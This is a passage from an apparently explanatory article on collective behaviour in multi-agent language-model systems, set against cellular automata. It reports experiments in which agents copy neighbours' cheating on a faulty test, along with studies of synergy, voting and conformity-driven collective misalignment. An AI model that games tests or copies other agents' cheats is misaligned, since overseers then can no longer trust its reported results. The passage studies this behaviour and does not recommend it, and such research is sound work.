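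The largest experiment had 12 networks of 256 agents. In some networks, the agents formed a 16 × 16 grid with edges that wrapped round, and each agent saw the code that its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. This is nearly the layout of a cellular automaton. In the other networks, Vaid reshuffled the links. Every network had 65 planted agents, one that always cheated and 64 that were always honest, and no submission carried a label. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent within three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

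Neighbours may cheat for a shared reason, so the gap between 44 and 2 per cent doesn't by itself prove copying. Most of the first cheats can't have been copies, because 11 per cent of the 191 unplanted agents cheated in the first round, but only six of the 191, about 3 per cent, were neighbours of the planted cheater. A separate experiment, in which 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, suggests a reason. The results also depended on the task, since no agent cheated on the second problem that Vaid used in the networks.

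A safety test of one agent working alone would have shown the 7 per cent but not the 94 per cent. Revealing the tendency doesn't take a whole network, though, because one agent was enough in several experiments where Vaid wrote the record in advance. Without such a record, a test can miss the tendency, just as it can miss an entry in a rule table if the relevant neighbourhood never occurs.

### What a group adds to its members

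A group whose agents only copy one another is still just a collection of agents. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) measured whether a group carries information that none of its members carries. Ten agents each choose a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's choices or know how many others there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

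If the target is 100 and all ten choose 8, the total is too low. If all ten then switch to 12, it is too high, and they can alternate forever. They reach 100 if only five switch, so they have to behave differently from one another.

Riedl looks for synergy, which is information that several agents provide only jointly. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the group's next result is 1 if exactly one of them chose 1. Either choice alone says nothing about the result, but the two together determine it. One of Riedl's measures is

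*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

where *V* is the group's total error, *X*ₖ is the choice of agent *k*, and *I* is mutual information. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the individual choices do when their contributions are added up. If several agents carry the same information, the sum counts it repeatedly, so the score can be negative even when there is synergy.

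Riedl ran 600 groups with three kinds of prompt. The first gave only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. All three produced faint signs of synergy. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups individually passed the usual 5 per cent significance test, fewer than would be expected by chance, so the evidence comes from combining many groups.

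The prompts changed how the groups coordinated. The choices of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error only under the last prompt, and even then they predicted it no better than the choices of the best two of them. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the prompts. Synergy predicted success only in groups whose agents also shared information about the common goal. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses the study as an example of how to test claims that a team is more than the sum of its parts. But the study covers only one game, and a synergy score doesn't show what the agents do with the information.

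*Cognitive Cells* (Ferreira, 2026) takes its method directly from cellular automata. The unit is a small language model that stays fixed during a study, and Ferreira varies only the number of copies, how they connect, how much they can communicate and how they reach a joint answer. Ferreira points out that a language model can already solve tasks by itself, so a group may succeed only because its members do. Cellular automata don't have this problem. A cell in the Game of Life can do nothing useful alone, so anything useful that a pattern does must come from interaction.

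Voting provides a baseline for telling these apart. If three models are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70 per cent when they always make the same mistakes. In Ferreira's experiments, adding copies helped only when their errors weren't too similar. Debating, writing on a shared board and revising one another's answers did no better than voting with the same resources.

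Communication did help when the evidence was too long to fit in any one model's memory. Whether a group could solve such a task depended on how well a single model could pass on several facts at once. So a group can do something that none of its members can do alone, and measuring one member can still predict whether the group will succeed.

### Where the comparison with automata fails

Imitation is much simpler than computation by particles. To predict how an opinion or a cheat will spread, researchers mainly need to know how likely one agent is to adopt it, given how many others already have. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured this likelihood in groups of 20 to 500 agents. An S-shaped curve with two parameters, one for the majority's influence and one for the agent's own bias, fitted groups of every size.

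*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that agents playing a coordination game can develop biases that none of them has alone. But above a certain group size, the simulations matched a mean-field theory. The same kind of theory failed on the learned memory rules, where the outcome depends on the shapes of islands. It would also fail on a density contest between two blocks, since you can't tell from the average density which particle will reach the end of its block first. Part of the difference comes from how the agents are connected. Averages work best when every agent responds to the whole group, and agents that see only a few neighbours could form patterns that averages miss.

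The agents are also far more complicated than cells. A density cell's entire behaviour fits in 128 bits, while an agent's response depends on its instructions, its earlier work and the wording of the record. Two agents running the same model can therefore behave differently, and different models vary even more. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A measurement of one model's response may not hold for another, and it doesn't explain why the model responds as it does.
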